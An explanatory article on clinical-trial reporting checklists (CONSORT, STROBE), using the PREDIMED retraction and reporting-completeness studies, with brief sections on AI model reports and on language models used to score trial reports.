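# Reporting checklists as disclosure standards, from clinical trials to AI safety results

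## What is a reporting guideline?

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum information that a report of a given type of study should contain, usually accompanied by a longer explanatory document. Medical researchers and journal editors began writing these checklists in the 1990s because readers often could not tell from an article how investigators had carried out a clinical trial. The best known, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), covers randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. Hundreds of other guidelines now exist in health research, and machine learning has its own.

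### The PREDIMED trial

PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, illustrates what readers lose when a report leaves out how people were assigned to groups. In *Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease with a Mediterranean Diet*, Estruch, Ros and colleagues (2013) reported on 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease. One group followed a Mediterranean diet with free olive oil, another followed the diet with free nuts, and a control group received advice to eat less fat. The primary outcome, the measurement named in advance as the main test of the study's question, was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. Over a median of 4.8 years, the rate of these events was about 30% lower in the olive oil group and 28% lower in the nut group than in the control group.

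The article included very little detail about how participants were assigned to groups. They were randomly assigned to the three groups in equal proportions, and randomisation "was performed centrally by means of a computer-generated random-number sequence".

For about a fifth of the participants, that description was wrong or doubtful. When the investigators recruited a second person from the same household, they gave that person the first one's diet. One of the 11 sites assigned diets by clinic instead of by individual, and another seems to have used its randomisation tables inconsistently. The investigators disclosed this five years later, when they withdrew the article and published a new version, Estruch and colleagues (2018), *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet*. The scientist Hilda Bastian (2018) reports in *A Mediterranean diet trial’s retraction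 and republication leaves a trail of questions* that these problems affected 1,588 people, including 425 who were given the same diet as someone in their household.

When couples are assigned to the same diet, a recruiter who knows that a husband is on the olive oil diet also knows which diet his wife will get, and may decide, consciously or not, whether to enrol her on that basis. The usual safeguard is allocation concealment, which keeps the next assignment unknown to those enrolling participants so that they cannot steer people into a group. When whole clinics are assigned to a diet, one clinic's patients may be poorer or sicker than another's, and the resulting differences in health can be wrongly attributed to the diet. Either effect might have been small, but in 2013 nobody outside the trial could estimate it.

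The problem came to light because the investigators had reported baseline data (participants' characteristics at the start). In 2017 John Carlisle analysed such data from more than 5,000 randomised trials, looking for differences between groups that chance would rarely produce. PREDIMED was among the trials he flagged.

Many trial reports don't explain how patients were randomised. Hotopf and colleagues examined reports of 122 randomised trials of treatments for depression and found that only one gave any details of the randomisation, a finding cited in *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency* (2008). The word "randomised" alone is not good evidence that a trial used an acceptable method. For *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009), Wu, Li and colleagues interviewed the researchers behind 2,235 trials described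 as randomised and asked how they had assigned their patients. Only 207 of the trials, or 9.3%, had used an acceptable method. Of the remaining researchers, 1,913 did not fully understand what randomisation requires, while 115 understood it and used the label anyway. The interviewers' standard was strict (they rejected coin-tossing in front of the patient), but that is unlikely to explain why so few trials met it.

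### Conduct, reporting and truth

A reporting checklist deals directly only with whether the investigators reported a study fully. People often confuse this with whether the investigators did the study well or whether its conclusion is true.

Completeness of reporting is the share of applicable checklist items that a report adequately covers. Researchers may also count how many trials adequately report each item. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) gives both these counts and total scores. A total score doesn't show which items are missing. A report that covers 24 of 30 applicable items scores 80% even if the method of randomisation is one of the six it leaves out.

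Reviewers assess how well a study was done separately from how well it was reported. They do this partly by judging its risk of bias, which is how far its design or conduct could have distorted its result. They usually have to rely on the published article, so missing details can prevent them from making a firm judgement. In a 2026 systematic review, *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise*, the reviewers found no description of allocation concealment in half of the studies, so they could not rate that part of the risk of bias with confidence. They were right not to conclude that concealment had failed, because, as Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the protocols of some trials show proper concealment that the published reports never mentioned.

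So a well-conducted trial can be poorly reported, whereas PREDIMED's report had a respectable sentence about computer-generated numbers that hid a lapse in conduct. Across many trials, though, poor reporting and poor conduct tend to go together. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment yield larger estimates of treatment effects than trials reported to have adequate concealment. A missing description is therefore a reason for some suspicion, but it doesn't show whether a particular trial was conducted well.

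PREDIMED also had a weakness that its investigators reported openly. The dietary advice they printed for the control group overlapped with the Mediterranean diet on fruit, vegetables and fish. They also explained that for the first three years control participants received a leaflet once a year, while the other groups had training sessions every quarter. Two reviews by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, excluded the trial because of inadequacies in its control group. Reviewers for NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, found the trial hard to interpret for a similar reason and judged it at "serious" risk of bias for individual cardiovascular outcomes. All of them did so before the randomisation problem was public. Readers could allow for the weakness in the control group because the investigators had described it, but they had no way to allow for the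 unreported household rule.

Better reporting did not settle whether the diet protects the heart. In the 2018 version the estimates barely moved, and they stayed similar when the investigators left out all 1,588 doubtful participants. The investigators did soften their wording, from concluding in 2013 that the diet "reduced the incidence" of cardiovascular events to writing in 2018 only that the incidence was lower among people assigned to it. Bastian was still not convinced. Of the three components of the primary outcome, only stroke showed a statistically significant difference, and not in every analysis. The investigators had also provided no protocol for the reanalysis, so readers could not tell whether they had reported its results selectively. Whether or not her doubts are right, Bastian could state them precisely because the new report contained more information.

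The CONSORT group makes the same distinction about its own checklist, warning in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) that it is not an instrument for assessing the quality of a trial. For example, an author who writes "we assigned patients by date of birth" has reported a bad method clearly.

### From SORT to EQUATOR

Journals gave authors instructions long before CONSORT, but the guides that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors issued in the late 1970s covered only formatting. Pressure for more demanding guidance grew in the early 1990s, partly because of new data on allocation concealment, which researchers discussed at a 1993 meeting. In 1994 two initiatives, SORT (Standardised Reporting of Trials) and another named after Asilomar, proposed what trial reports should contain. These proposals led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996.

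The CONSORT group revised the list in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Starting with the 2001 revision, it also published a paper explaining the reasoning behind each item and giving an example of good reporting. The group feared that a list of demands without explanations would look dogmatic, according to *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010). Doug Altman, one of the statisticians behind CONSORT, had stated the aim in 1996: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

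STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) followed in 2007. It applies the same approach to studies in which investigators observe people without assigning treatments. It covers only the three main study designs in epidemiology, but extensions can cover others, such as genetic association studies.

By then guidelines were multiplying, and authors needed help finding the right one. According to *Strategies to improve the quality of reporting nursing research*, the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research) grew out of a project that received British funding in 2006, and the network officially launched in 2008. It keeps a searchable database of guidelines and trains researchers and editors to use them. The database held 468 guidelines in 2022, according to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*. Their quality varies.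 Moher and colleagues cite a systematic review of 81 guidelines, which found that they were often developed inadequately.

A reporting guideline has no force until someone adopts it, and in medicine the adopters have mostly been journals. Endorsement is a journal's statement that authors should or must follow a guideline, whether or not anyone checks that they did. The term covers very different levels of pressure. Turner and colleagues count an approving editorial, a recommendation or requirement in the instructions to authors, or a demand that authors submit a completed checklist with the manuscript. Orduña-Malea, Alonso-Arroyo and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating the online impact of reporting guidelines for randomised trial reports* that more than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, typically through a supportive statement in the instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues also wanted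 to assess enforcement, but found too little information on what editors do.

### How the CONSORT group wrote the 2025 list

Moher and colleagues' definition of a reporting guideline requires an explicit method of development, and they consider a consensus process a crucial part of that method. A checklist that one expert wrote alone would not qualify, even if its contents were sensible. They list 18 steps for developing a guideline, from establishing that it is needed to updating it years later. The 2025 revision of CONSORT followed guidance of this kind.

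Substantive work began after January 2020, when the CONSORT group joined the group behind SPIRIT, the companion guideline for trial protocols. The team first reviewed the literature for comments on the 2010 version and built a database of evidence on CONSORT and on risk of bias. It then added suggestions from the researchers who led the writing of more specialised guidelines, and used all this material to draft a list of possible changes.

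The list then went to a Delphi survey, in which organisers question a group of experts in several rounds and revise each questionnaire based on the previous answers. Participants can reconsider their answers without arguing face to face, and many more people can take part than would fit in a meeting. For CONSORT 2025, 317 people responded to the first round, 303 to the second and 290 to the third. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that each item belonged in the checklist, and could comment or propose new items.

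Thirty invited experts discussed the results at a two-day online meeting in March 2023. The organisers ran anonymous polls where opinions differed, but these were advisory, and the group set no formal threshold for consensus. A smaller executive group settled the wording in Oxford the following month and sent the draft to the meeting's attendees for comment. The final version, published in April 2025, has 30 items and a diagram of how participants move through a trial. The group added seven items to the 2010 list, revised three and deleted one.

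This is a serious procedure, and it can establish agreement among informed people about what readers need. The survey's participants included 198 statisticians, methodologists and epidemiologists, 58 clinicians and 17 patient representatives, with some people counted in more than one role. Some volunteered through a form on the project's website. The list therefore mainly reflects the needs of people who appraise trials professionally, which is reasonable for a technical document but is not the same as surveying all readers.

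Participants can agree to include an item without evidence that it relates to bias. Moher and colleagues write that research should ideally support the inclusion of each item, as a study of allocation concealment did for the first CONSORT list, but they concede that there are few such cases. More often, participants include an item because they consider the information important for judging a study, sometimes with evidence that authors frequently omit it.

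Consensus cannot show that a list changes behaviour. The 290 people who completed the third round rated what authors *should* report. Whether authors do so depends on whether they read and understand the guideline, and on whether an editor sends the manuscript back when something is missing. Measuring a guideline's effect requires comparing published reports written with and without it, and in 2010 Moher and colleagues observed that few guidelines had been evaluated this way.

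### Reports on AI models

AI developers also publish test results that outsiders have to take from a written account. A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests. A safety result is a reported finding about a model's dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or safeguards, for instance that the model gave novices no useful help in planning a cyberattack. Many of these results concern a private model, meaning one whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), training data or tested version outsiders cannot inspect, even if they can use a product built on it. The written report matters more here than for a diet trial such as PREDIMED, which a sceptic with enough money and patience could repeat with olive oil and nuts that anyone can buy. A sceptic cannot rerun a safety test on a private model,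 because the developer may have tested a version that it never released, perhaps one without the usual safeguards. If the model report omits how many attempts the model had, or who decided what counted as useful help, readers can find out only from the developer or someone to whom the developer gave access.

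## What do CONSORT and STROBE ask authors to report?

CONSORT 2025 lists its 30 items in the order of a journal article, from the title to the limitations. This order suits authors filling in the list, but it makes it harder to see what the items are for. Most items help readers judge one of four things: whether bias could have distorted the result, whether the investigators reported selectively, how precise the estimate is, and whether it applies to other patients. The grouping below is loose because some items serve more than one purpose.

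| What readers can judge | CONSORT 2025 items |
|---|---|
| Bias | 17 random sequence; 18 allocation concealment; 19 who had access to the sequence; 20 blinding; 21b–c who counts in the analysis and how authors handled missing data; 22 participant flow; 25 baseline data |
| Selective reporting | 2 registration; 3 protocol and analysis plan; 4 data and code; 5 funding and conflicts of interest; 10 changes after the start; 14 outcomes; 21d and 28 additional analyses |
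| Precision | 16 sample size and interim analyses; 21a statistical methods; 26 results with effect sizes |
| Applicability | 11 setting; 12 eligibility; 13 and 24 treatment as planned and as delivered; 15 and 27 harms; 23 dates and reason for ending |
| Context | 1 title and abstract; 6 background; 7 objectives; 8 patient and public involvement; 9 design; 29 interpretation; 30 limitations |

### Bias

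Random assignment protects a trial only if nobody can predict or influence the next assignment, so authors report who generated the random sequence and how. Wu and colleagues showed through interviews that the word "random" alone is not enough. Some investigators have used it for alternating patients between groups or sorting them by hospital number, which lets a recruiter foresee the next assignment.

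Item 17 also covers restrictions on the sequence, which can undermine the randomisation. Many trials assign people in blocks to keep the groups the same size. In a block of four, two people get the drug and two get the comparison treatment, in random order. A recruiter who knows the block size and has seen the first two patients get the drug knows that the next two will get the comparison treatment. Such predictions are easiest in an open trial, where staff learn each assignment immediately. Investigators can guard against them by using larger blocks or varying the block size at random, so authors should report the block sizes and whether recruiters knew them. In their explanatory paper, Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 open trials in which the use of small blocks was associated with subversion of the assignments.

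Under CONSORT, authors describe the mechanism they used to conceal allocation, such as a central telephone service or sealed envelopes. Envelopes work only if they are opaque against a bright light, numbered in order, and opened after the recruiter has written the patient's name on them. In one trial that the CONSORT group presents as an example of good reporting, the researchers lined the envelopes with aluminium foil and put carbon paper inside to copy the patient's details onto the allocation card. They also videotaped the sealed envelopes so that a colleague could check them later. Few trials need to go that far, but this description lets readers judge how hard it would have been to cheat.

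Blinding means keeping treatment assignments, once made, from people whom the knowledge might influence. Patients who know that they are on the new drug may report feeling better, and an assessor who knows may score them more generously. Unlike concealment, blinding is sometimes impossible, as when a trial compares surgery with exercise, but authors can still report who was blinded and who was not. Readers can't learn this from the usual phrase, "double blind". Researchers surveyed trial authors about 200 trials described as double blind and found 18 different combinations of blinded groups. About one trial in five had failed to blind the participants, the care providers or the data collectors. CONSORT also asks authors to explain how they achieved blinding, because a placebo with a different taste or colour can reveal who is receiving it.

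### An example of participant flow

Even properly randomised groups can become different from each other when people leave the trial, so CONSORT includes a flow diagram that shows the number of people in each group at every stage and the reasons for losses.

Take an invented trial of a drug for chronic back pain. The investigators assess 2,600 people, exclude 400 who don't meet the entry criteria and 200 who decline, and randomise the remaining 2,000. The primary outcome is recovery after six months. The lower part of the diagram would contain these numbers:

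| Stage | Drug | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Started the assigned treatment | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost before six months | 300 | 50 |
| Lost because of side effects or worse pain | 240 | 10 |
| Analysed for the primary outcome | 700 | 950 |
| Recovered | 420 | 475 |

Among the people analysed, 60% of those on the drug recovered, compared with 50% of those under usual care. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the data), so the drug appears to work.

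Now suppose the investigators trace all 350 missing people and find that only 30 of the 300 who left the drug group recovered, compared with 25 of the 50 who left usual care. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. By that count, 450 of the 1,000 people assigned to the drug recovered, compared with 500 of the 1,000 assigned to usual care. The drug now looks harmful, by 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 9. The first analysis compared nearly all the usual-care patients with only those drug patients who could tolerate the drug.

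An article that omitted the diagram could hide this without stating anything false. It might report that the investigators randomised 2,000 patients, followed 82.5% of them for six months and found recovery rates of 60% and 50%. Readers would notice the fairly high loss to follow-up, but would not know that six of every seven missing patients came from the drug group.

The diagram doesn't show the missing outcomes, but readers can use it to work out how much they matter. Assuming half of the 50 people missing from usual care recovered, the groups would tie if 80 of the 300 missing drug patients (27%) recovered. Most of those 300 left because of side effects or worse pain, so a recovery rate below 27% is quite plausible, and a careful reader would not rely on the headline result.

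Trials often lose participants. A recent review of trials from four leading general medical journals found that the median share of participants with a missing outcome was around 9%, and a review of palliative care trials estimated 23%. Authors can fill the gaps with estimates, but every method depends on assumptions about the people who left. One popular method carries each person's last measurement forward to the end of the trial, which assumes that it would not have changed after they left. CONSORT 2025 therefore asks authors to describe how they handled missing data, and the explanatory paper recommends avoiding labels such as "modified intention-to-treat" because authors use them for different exclusions.

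### Selective reporting

Investigators who measure many outcomes in many ways can publish only the flattering results. Readers can detect this only by comparing the article with a record that the investigators made before they saw the data. CONSORT therefore requires authors to report the trial's registration number and date, and where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. Since 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy has been to consider only trials that investigators registered before enrolling the first participant. A registry entry often leaves much open to interpretation, so the full protocol is the better record.

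SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), CONSORT's companion guideline for trial protocols, dates from 2013. The joint revision in 2025 aligned the wording of the two checklists, so readers can now compare a trial's protocol with its report item by item.

CONSORT asks authors to define each outcome precisely, and "depression" alone is too vague. They should specify the measurement (such as the total score on a named scale), the metric for each person (such as the final score or the change since the start), the way of combining people's results (such as the average score or the proportion whose score fell by half) and the time point. Suppose investigators measure depression at four visits and leave the other choices open. With two metrics and two ways of combining results, they would have 16 possible versions of the result and could pick whichever looks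 best.

Changing the plan is often legitimate if authors disclose the change and when they made it. In one trial, the board monitoring the data noticed that fewer people were dying than expected, so the planned trial was too small to answer its original question. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for cardiovascular reasons. The authors explained the change and the reason for it, and reported that the board's analysis had been masked, so it did not reveal which group was which. A change is much more suspicious when investigators make it after seeing which treatment is doing better.

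Authors must also separate the analyses they planned from those they added later. This matters most for subgroups, because checking enough of them will usually turn up one that seems to benefit. In a survey of 72 surgical trials in high-impact journals, 27 reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses, 91% of which were unplanned.

Funding and conflicts of interest belong here because they indicate who had a motive to be selective. A review of 75 methodological studies found that industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. What the funder did is more informative than who the funder was. Trials exaggerated effects by 12% on average when there was a high risk that an industry funder had influenced the design, analysis or reporting. For industry-funded trials in general, the average was 5%, which could be due to chance. Yet half of 200 trial publications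 from 2015 did not report the funder's role.

### Precision

A sample size calculation shows how large a difference the investigators hoped to detect and how likely they were to detect it. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more people. The investigators in two eczema trials first planned for 200 participants in each, enough to detect a 3-point difference on a symptom scale. When new research suggested that smaller changes were also meaningful, they lowered the target to 2.5 points, and the required number rose to 303. Without the calculation, readers can't tell whether a trial that found "no difference" had a reasonable chance of finding one.

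Readers can also use the planned size to tell whether a trial stopped early. Investigators who check the results repeatedly and stop when the difference looks impressive may stop when chance has exaggerated the effect. CONSORT therefore asks authors to report interim analyses, the rules for stopping and why the trial ended. In a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, the median number of outcome events was only 66, and the trials with the fewest events tended to show the largest effects. In 48 of the trials, the authors did not say whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop.

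For each outcome, authors should give the result in each group, the size of the effect and a confidence interval. Reporting only that a difference was "not significant" is inadequate, because the interval may still include a benefit that patients would care about. For yes-or-no outcomes, authors should give both relative and absolute effects, because both clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate benefits when they see only the relative figure. In a trial of early treatment for newborn babies, 31.9% of those treated early died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of delivery, compared with 38.2% of those treated later and selectively. This is a relative reduction of 16% and an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points. If the risk in the group treated later had been 1%, the same relative reduction would have spared fewer than two babies in a thousand.

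### Applicability and harms

A sound result may still be useless to a doctor whose patients or hospital differ from those in the trial. Authors are therefore asked to report who was eligible, where the trial took place and, for treatments that depend on skill, what qualifications the providers needed. An operation may be safe only when performed by surgeons who do it every week. In a systematic review of surgical trials, only 3% of articles reported the volume of work at the sites.

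Authors should describe the treatment in enough detail for someone else to give it, and then say what participants actually received. In a trial of drugs that prevent blood clots, one group was supposed to stop taking aspirin after three months. The authors reported that 14.4% of that group were still taking it at six months, so readers know the groups' treatments differed slightly less than planned. In a review of 192 drug trials in high-impact journals, only a third of the publications reported whether patients took their medication. Authors should also report care outside the trial's own treatments, especially if one group received more of it.

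CONSORT covers harms in two places, because the number in a results table depends heavily on how the investigators looked for them. Asking every participant about nausea at each visit will produce more cases than waiting for people to complain. In a review of 184 drug trials from four prominent journals, 28% gave no details of how the investigators collected data on harms, and 89% did not specify who decided whether the drug was responsible. The CONSORT group prefers the word "harms" to "safety", and wants authors to list all harms, with no threshold for inclusion. If investigators looked systematically for a harm and found no cases, they should report zero cases.

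### What changed in 2025

The seven additions in the 2025 revision, according to Hopewell and colleagues, cover:

- data sharing;
- authors' conflicts of interest;
- involvement of patients and the public in running the trial;
- eligibility of sites and of the people delivering treatment;
- methods for assessing harms;
- who is in each analysis and how authors handled missing data;
- treatment as delivered, including other care.

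The group rewrote three items. The protocol item now includes the statistical analysis plan, the item on changes mentions unplanned outcomes and analyses, and the results item requires the number of people with available data at each time point. The group also deleted one item, on whether the findings generalise, and made it part of the item on limitations.

A new section on open science, near the top of the list, brings together registration, protocol, data and code, funding and conflicts of interest. The data item is the most ambitious, because access to the raw records would let outsiders verify a result instead of trusting the description. When researchers obtained individual participants' data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, they found evidence of important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. But item 4 requires only a statement of where and how others can get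 the data, and an author who refuses to share and gives a sensible reason also satisfies it. Both of the CONSORT group's examples of good reporting say that data are available on request, subject to approval. During the covid-19 pandemic, many authors who said they intended to share their data did not.

### STROBE

STROBE, the guideline for observational studies, covers three designs. A cohort study follows people over time and compares those who had some exposure, such as smoking, with those who did not. A case-control study starts with people who have a disease and compares their past exposures with those of people without it. A cross-sectional study examines everyone at one point in time.

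von Elm, Altman and colleagues (2007), in *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*, set out 22 items. One covers the title and abstract, two the introduction, nine the methods, five the results, four the discussion and one the funding. Eighteen are the same for all three designs. The other four, on participants, statistical methods, descriptive data and outcome data, have different versions for different designs. In a case-control study, for example, authors must explain how they chose the controls, whereas in a cohort study they must describe how they followed people up.

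Much of the STROBE checklist resembles CONSORT, but it has no counterpart to the items on sequence generation or concealment. The main concern is instead confounding, in which another factor affects the disease and is associated with the exposure. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, give the example of oral contraceptives. Doctors prescribe these less often to women with high blood pressure, so the women who take them may have less heart disease for that reason alone.

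An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose that contraceptives have no effect, and that heart disease strikes 1 in 1,000 women with normal blood pressure and 5 in 1,000 women with high blood pressure. Of 10,000 women who take the pill, 1,000 have high blood pressure, so 14 of the 10,000 develop heart disease. Of 10,000 who don't take it, 4,000 have high blood pressure, so 26 develop heart disease. The pill seems to cut the risk nearly in half. Comparing women with similar blood pressure makes the difference disappear, but readers can check that the investigators did this only if the article names the confounders and explains how the investigators measured and accounted for them. In one survey of 67 articles with adjusted analyses, it was mostly unclear how the authors had chosen what to adjust for.

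Adjustment works only for factors that someone thought of and measured reasonably well. Randomisation does not depend on identifying or measuring them, so no amount of detail in an observational report can fully replace it. But authors can estimate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain their result. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues did this for the finding that smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A hidden factor could explain the finding only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could think of a plausible candidate.

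The selection of participants can create an association where none exists. Some case-control studies found that children with leukaemia tended to have younger mothers than healthy children did. Young women with healthy children had been less likely to take part, so the control groups contained too few young mothers and the mothers of sick children looked unusually young by comparison. Authors following STROBE report how many people were eligible, how many took part and why others did not, separately for cases and controls.

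Missing data cause the same problem as in the back-pain trial. In HIV treatment programmes that did not actively trace patients, those who disappeared had started with a median count of 64 CD4 cells (immune cells that the virus destroys) per microlitre of blood, compared with 123 among those who stayed. Sicker patients were more likely to disappear from the records, so survival among the rest would have made the programmes look better than they were. The investigators reported the difference and excluded these programmes from later analyses. Where exclusion is impractical, authors can repeat the analysis under extreme assumptions about the missing data. Investigators comparing two generations of contraceptive pill lacked data on 26% of the women who had died but only 3% of the survivors. They repeated the analysis assuming first that all the pill users with missing data had taken the older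 type, then that all had taken the newer one.

### What makes an item useful

Some items give readers much more information than others. One STROBE item, "Describe any efforts to address potential sources of bias", is so broad that an author can satisfy it with a sentence about whatever bias comes to mind. Item 20a of CONSORT is better because it lists the people who might be blinded, which makes an omission obvious. Even statements that seem precise can need more detail. Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out that matching controls to cases "within five years" of age could mean that a 54-year-old's control is between 49 and 59, or that both are in the 50 to 54 age band.

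It also helps if readers can verify the item in the text. They can see whether an article gives the number of people lost from each group, and can check that the numbers add up. But CONSORT's item 29 requires the interpretation to be "consistent with results", and two competent readers may disagree about whether it is.

The best items also address a known way that readers can be misled. Researchers have tried to measure the bias from inadequate allocation concealment and sequence generation by taking meta-analyses, which combine trials of the same treatment, and comparing the trials that reported adequate methods with the rest. The most cited results come from Wood and colleagues, who examined 102 meta-analyses containing 804 trials. *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a review of dental trials, summarises their results: lack of concealment raised estimates of benefit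 by 17% on average, with increases of 31% for subjective outcomes such as pain and 9% for objective ones.

Estimates of the exaggeration linked to sequence generation have fallen. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, a study of physical therapy trials, cites an earlier study that put it at 12%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, pooled seven such studies and estimated 7%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 14%. The effect again seemed larger for subjective outcomes (10%, against 2% for objective ones), but the intervals overlapped so much that this difference may be due to chance. An exaggeration of 7% could account for much of an apparent benefit only if that benefit was small.

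The evidence on blinding is more mixed. Most studies have found larger effects in unblinded trials, but Hopewell and colleagues cite seven investigations that found no such link. The findings may differ partly because blinding matters little for outcomes like death, where an assessor's hopes cannot affect what is recorded.

Pildal and colleagues found that two-thirds of the conclusions of meta-analyses lost their support when the analyses included only trials with adequate allocation concealment. Some of that loss would occur even without bias, because discarding trials leaves fewer patients and wider confidence intervals.

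In these comparisons, researchers usually put trials with inadequate methods in the same category as trials whose reports were unclear. Some of the unclear trials had proper concealment, so the averages mix the effects of poor methods with those of poor reporting. Trials with weak methods may also differ from the others in their size, funding or patients. A reader therefore can't correct the result of a trial with unclear concealment by subtracting 17%.

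## Did reports become more complete after journals adopted the guidelines?

Trial reports have become more complete since the 1990s, but many still lack details that have long been on the CONSORT checklist. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from journals endorsing the checklist, because most of the evidence comes from comparing journals that chose to endorse it with journals that did not, or older reports with newer ones.

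### Trial reports in 2000 and 2006

*The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) is one of the broadest early measurements of how completely trials were reported. It compares 616 reports published in December 2006 and indexed in PubMed, the main public database of medical articles, with 519 from December 2000, shortly before the first revision of CONSORT. The 2006 reports came from 316 journals and covered every field of medicine. In the table, the figures for 2000 are the 2006 figures minus the changes that Hopewell and colleagues reported.

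| Detail in the report | December 2000 | December 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 45% | 53% |
| Sample size calculation | 27% | 45% |
| How the investigators made the random sequence | 21% | 34% |
| Allocation concealment | 18% | 25% |
| Who was blinded | 29% | 26% |

Ten years after the first CONSORT statement, 66% of reports did not explain how the investigators made the random sequence, 75% did not describe allocation concealment, and 47% did not define the primary outcome. The share of reports that identified who was blinded fell slightly, but this could be due to chance.

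These figures are low even though the standard was lenient. A report met the sample size criterion just by stating that the investigators had done a calculation. Only 28% of the 2006 reports included a flow diagram with the numbers assigned, treated and analysed in each group, and 1% gave the location of the protocol.

The mix of trials also differed between the two samples. Drug trials fell from 76% to 58%, while trials of surgery and other procedures rose from 10% to 21%. Surgical trials are often poorly reported, so this shift may have hidden some improvement. Different teams also read the two sets of articles, and small differences in how strictly they judged could matter when the changes are only 7 or 8 percentage points.

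Averages across all journals combine very different rates of reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 253 trials published in five leading medical journals in 2002 and 2003, in which 80% of reports described how the random assignment sequence was generated and 48% described how it was concealed. In a study of 7,422 trials in Chinese medical journals, the figures were 8% and 0.3%. Even in the leading journals, readers could not tell from about half the reports whether recruiters could have foreseen the next assignment.

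Studies of narrower groups of journals also show improvement. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* covers 284 trials published in high-impact journals between 1995 and 2010. Descriptions of concealment and flow diagrams became more common, and general medical journals did better than specialised ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2011), in *Methodological reporting of randomized controlled trials in major hepato-gastroenterology journals*, compared 99 trials from 1998 with 107 from 2008. Descriptions of sequence generation were 5.7 times as common in the later group, an increase that was possible only because at most 18% of the 1998 trials included them.

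### More recent measurements

Cochrane reviewers rate each source of bias in a trial as low, high or unclear. "Unclear" usually means that the report did not give enough information, so these ratings are a useful record of unclear reporting. Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of the CONSORT statement on the amount of “unclear” Risk*, collected them for 989 trials in 64 reviews published in late 2016.

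| Trials rated "unclear" | Up to 1995 | 1996–2000 | 2001–2009 | 2010 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 65% | 55% | 44% | 38% |
| Allocation concealment | 66% | 64% | 64% | 55% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 24% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| Selective reporting | 45% | 58% | 47% | 43% |

Reporting of sequence generation improved steadily. Reporting of concealment hardly changed until 2010, although concealment was the item with the best evidence when the CONSORT group wrote its first list. The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. An advantage of these ratings is that the reviewers who made them were trying to judge treatments, not CONSORT. But they may have excluded some of the worst trials from their reviews, and other research has found that reviewers often disagree about the same trial.

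Language models have made it possible to assess far more reports. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 open-access trial articles against the 2010 checklist. For each item, the model received the whole article, judged whether it met the criterion, and gave reasons and a level of confidence. The researchers kept only the high-confidence judgments, about 91% of the total. By this measure, articles published from 1966 to 1990 reported 27% of items, those from the 1990s reported 34%, and those from 2010 to 2024 reported 57%.

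The researchers also give rates for individual items, such as 16% for the allocation concealment mechanism, but these combine articles from all six decades and are a poor guide to current practice. The 57% is a better indication of the recent level, but it is also uncertain. Four people checked the model's work on 70 articles and judged 81% of its assessments correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. One common error was to treat something that had not happened, such as a change to the protocol, as something the authors had failed to report, so the researchers dropped four items. The model also read only the main article, so it may have missed details reported in a separate protocol.

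Another model might have produced a very different figure. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, used three models, all since superseded, to score the same 20 reports of immunology trials. The average score was 81% from ChatGPT-4o, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the reports came from journals that required authors to follow CONSORT, so the requirement could appear to be working fairly well or to be nearly half ignored, depending on the model. The models agreed on whether an article gave its scientific background but often disagreed on other items, for example whether it explained why the trial had ended. The study had no human assessment for comparison, so it could not show which model was most accurate.

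The gap of 26 points between the highest and lowest scores is almost as large as the 30-point rise that Srinivasan and colleagues found over several decades. The rise is still more credible than their absolute scores, because one model scored every article. If that model was consistently too strict or too lenient, its scores could still show a real rise, unless it misread older articles more often, for instance because of poor scans. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concludes that the models of the time could not reliably assess adherence without human supervision. But Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which even two trained reviewers reached only moderate agreement on whether reports described allocation concealment adequately, with a kappa of 0.53 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

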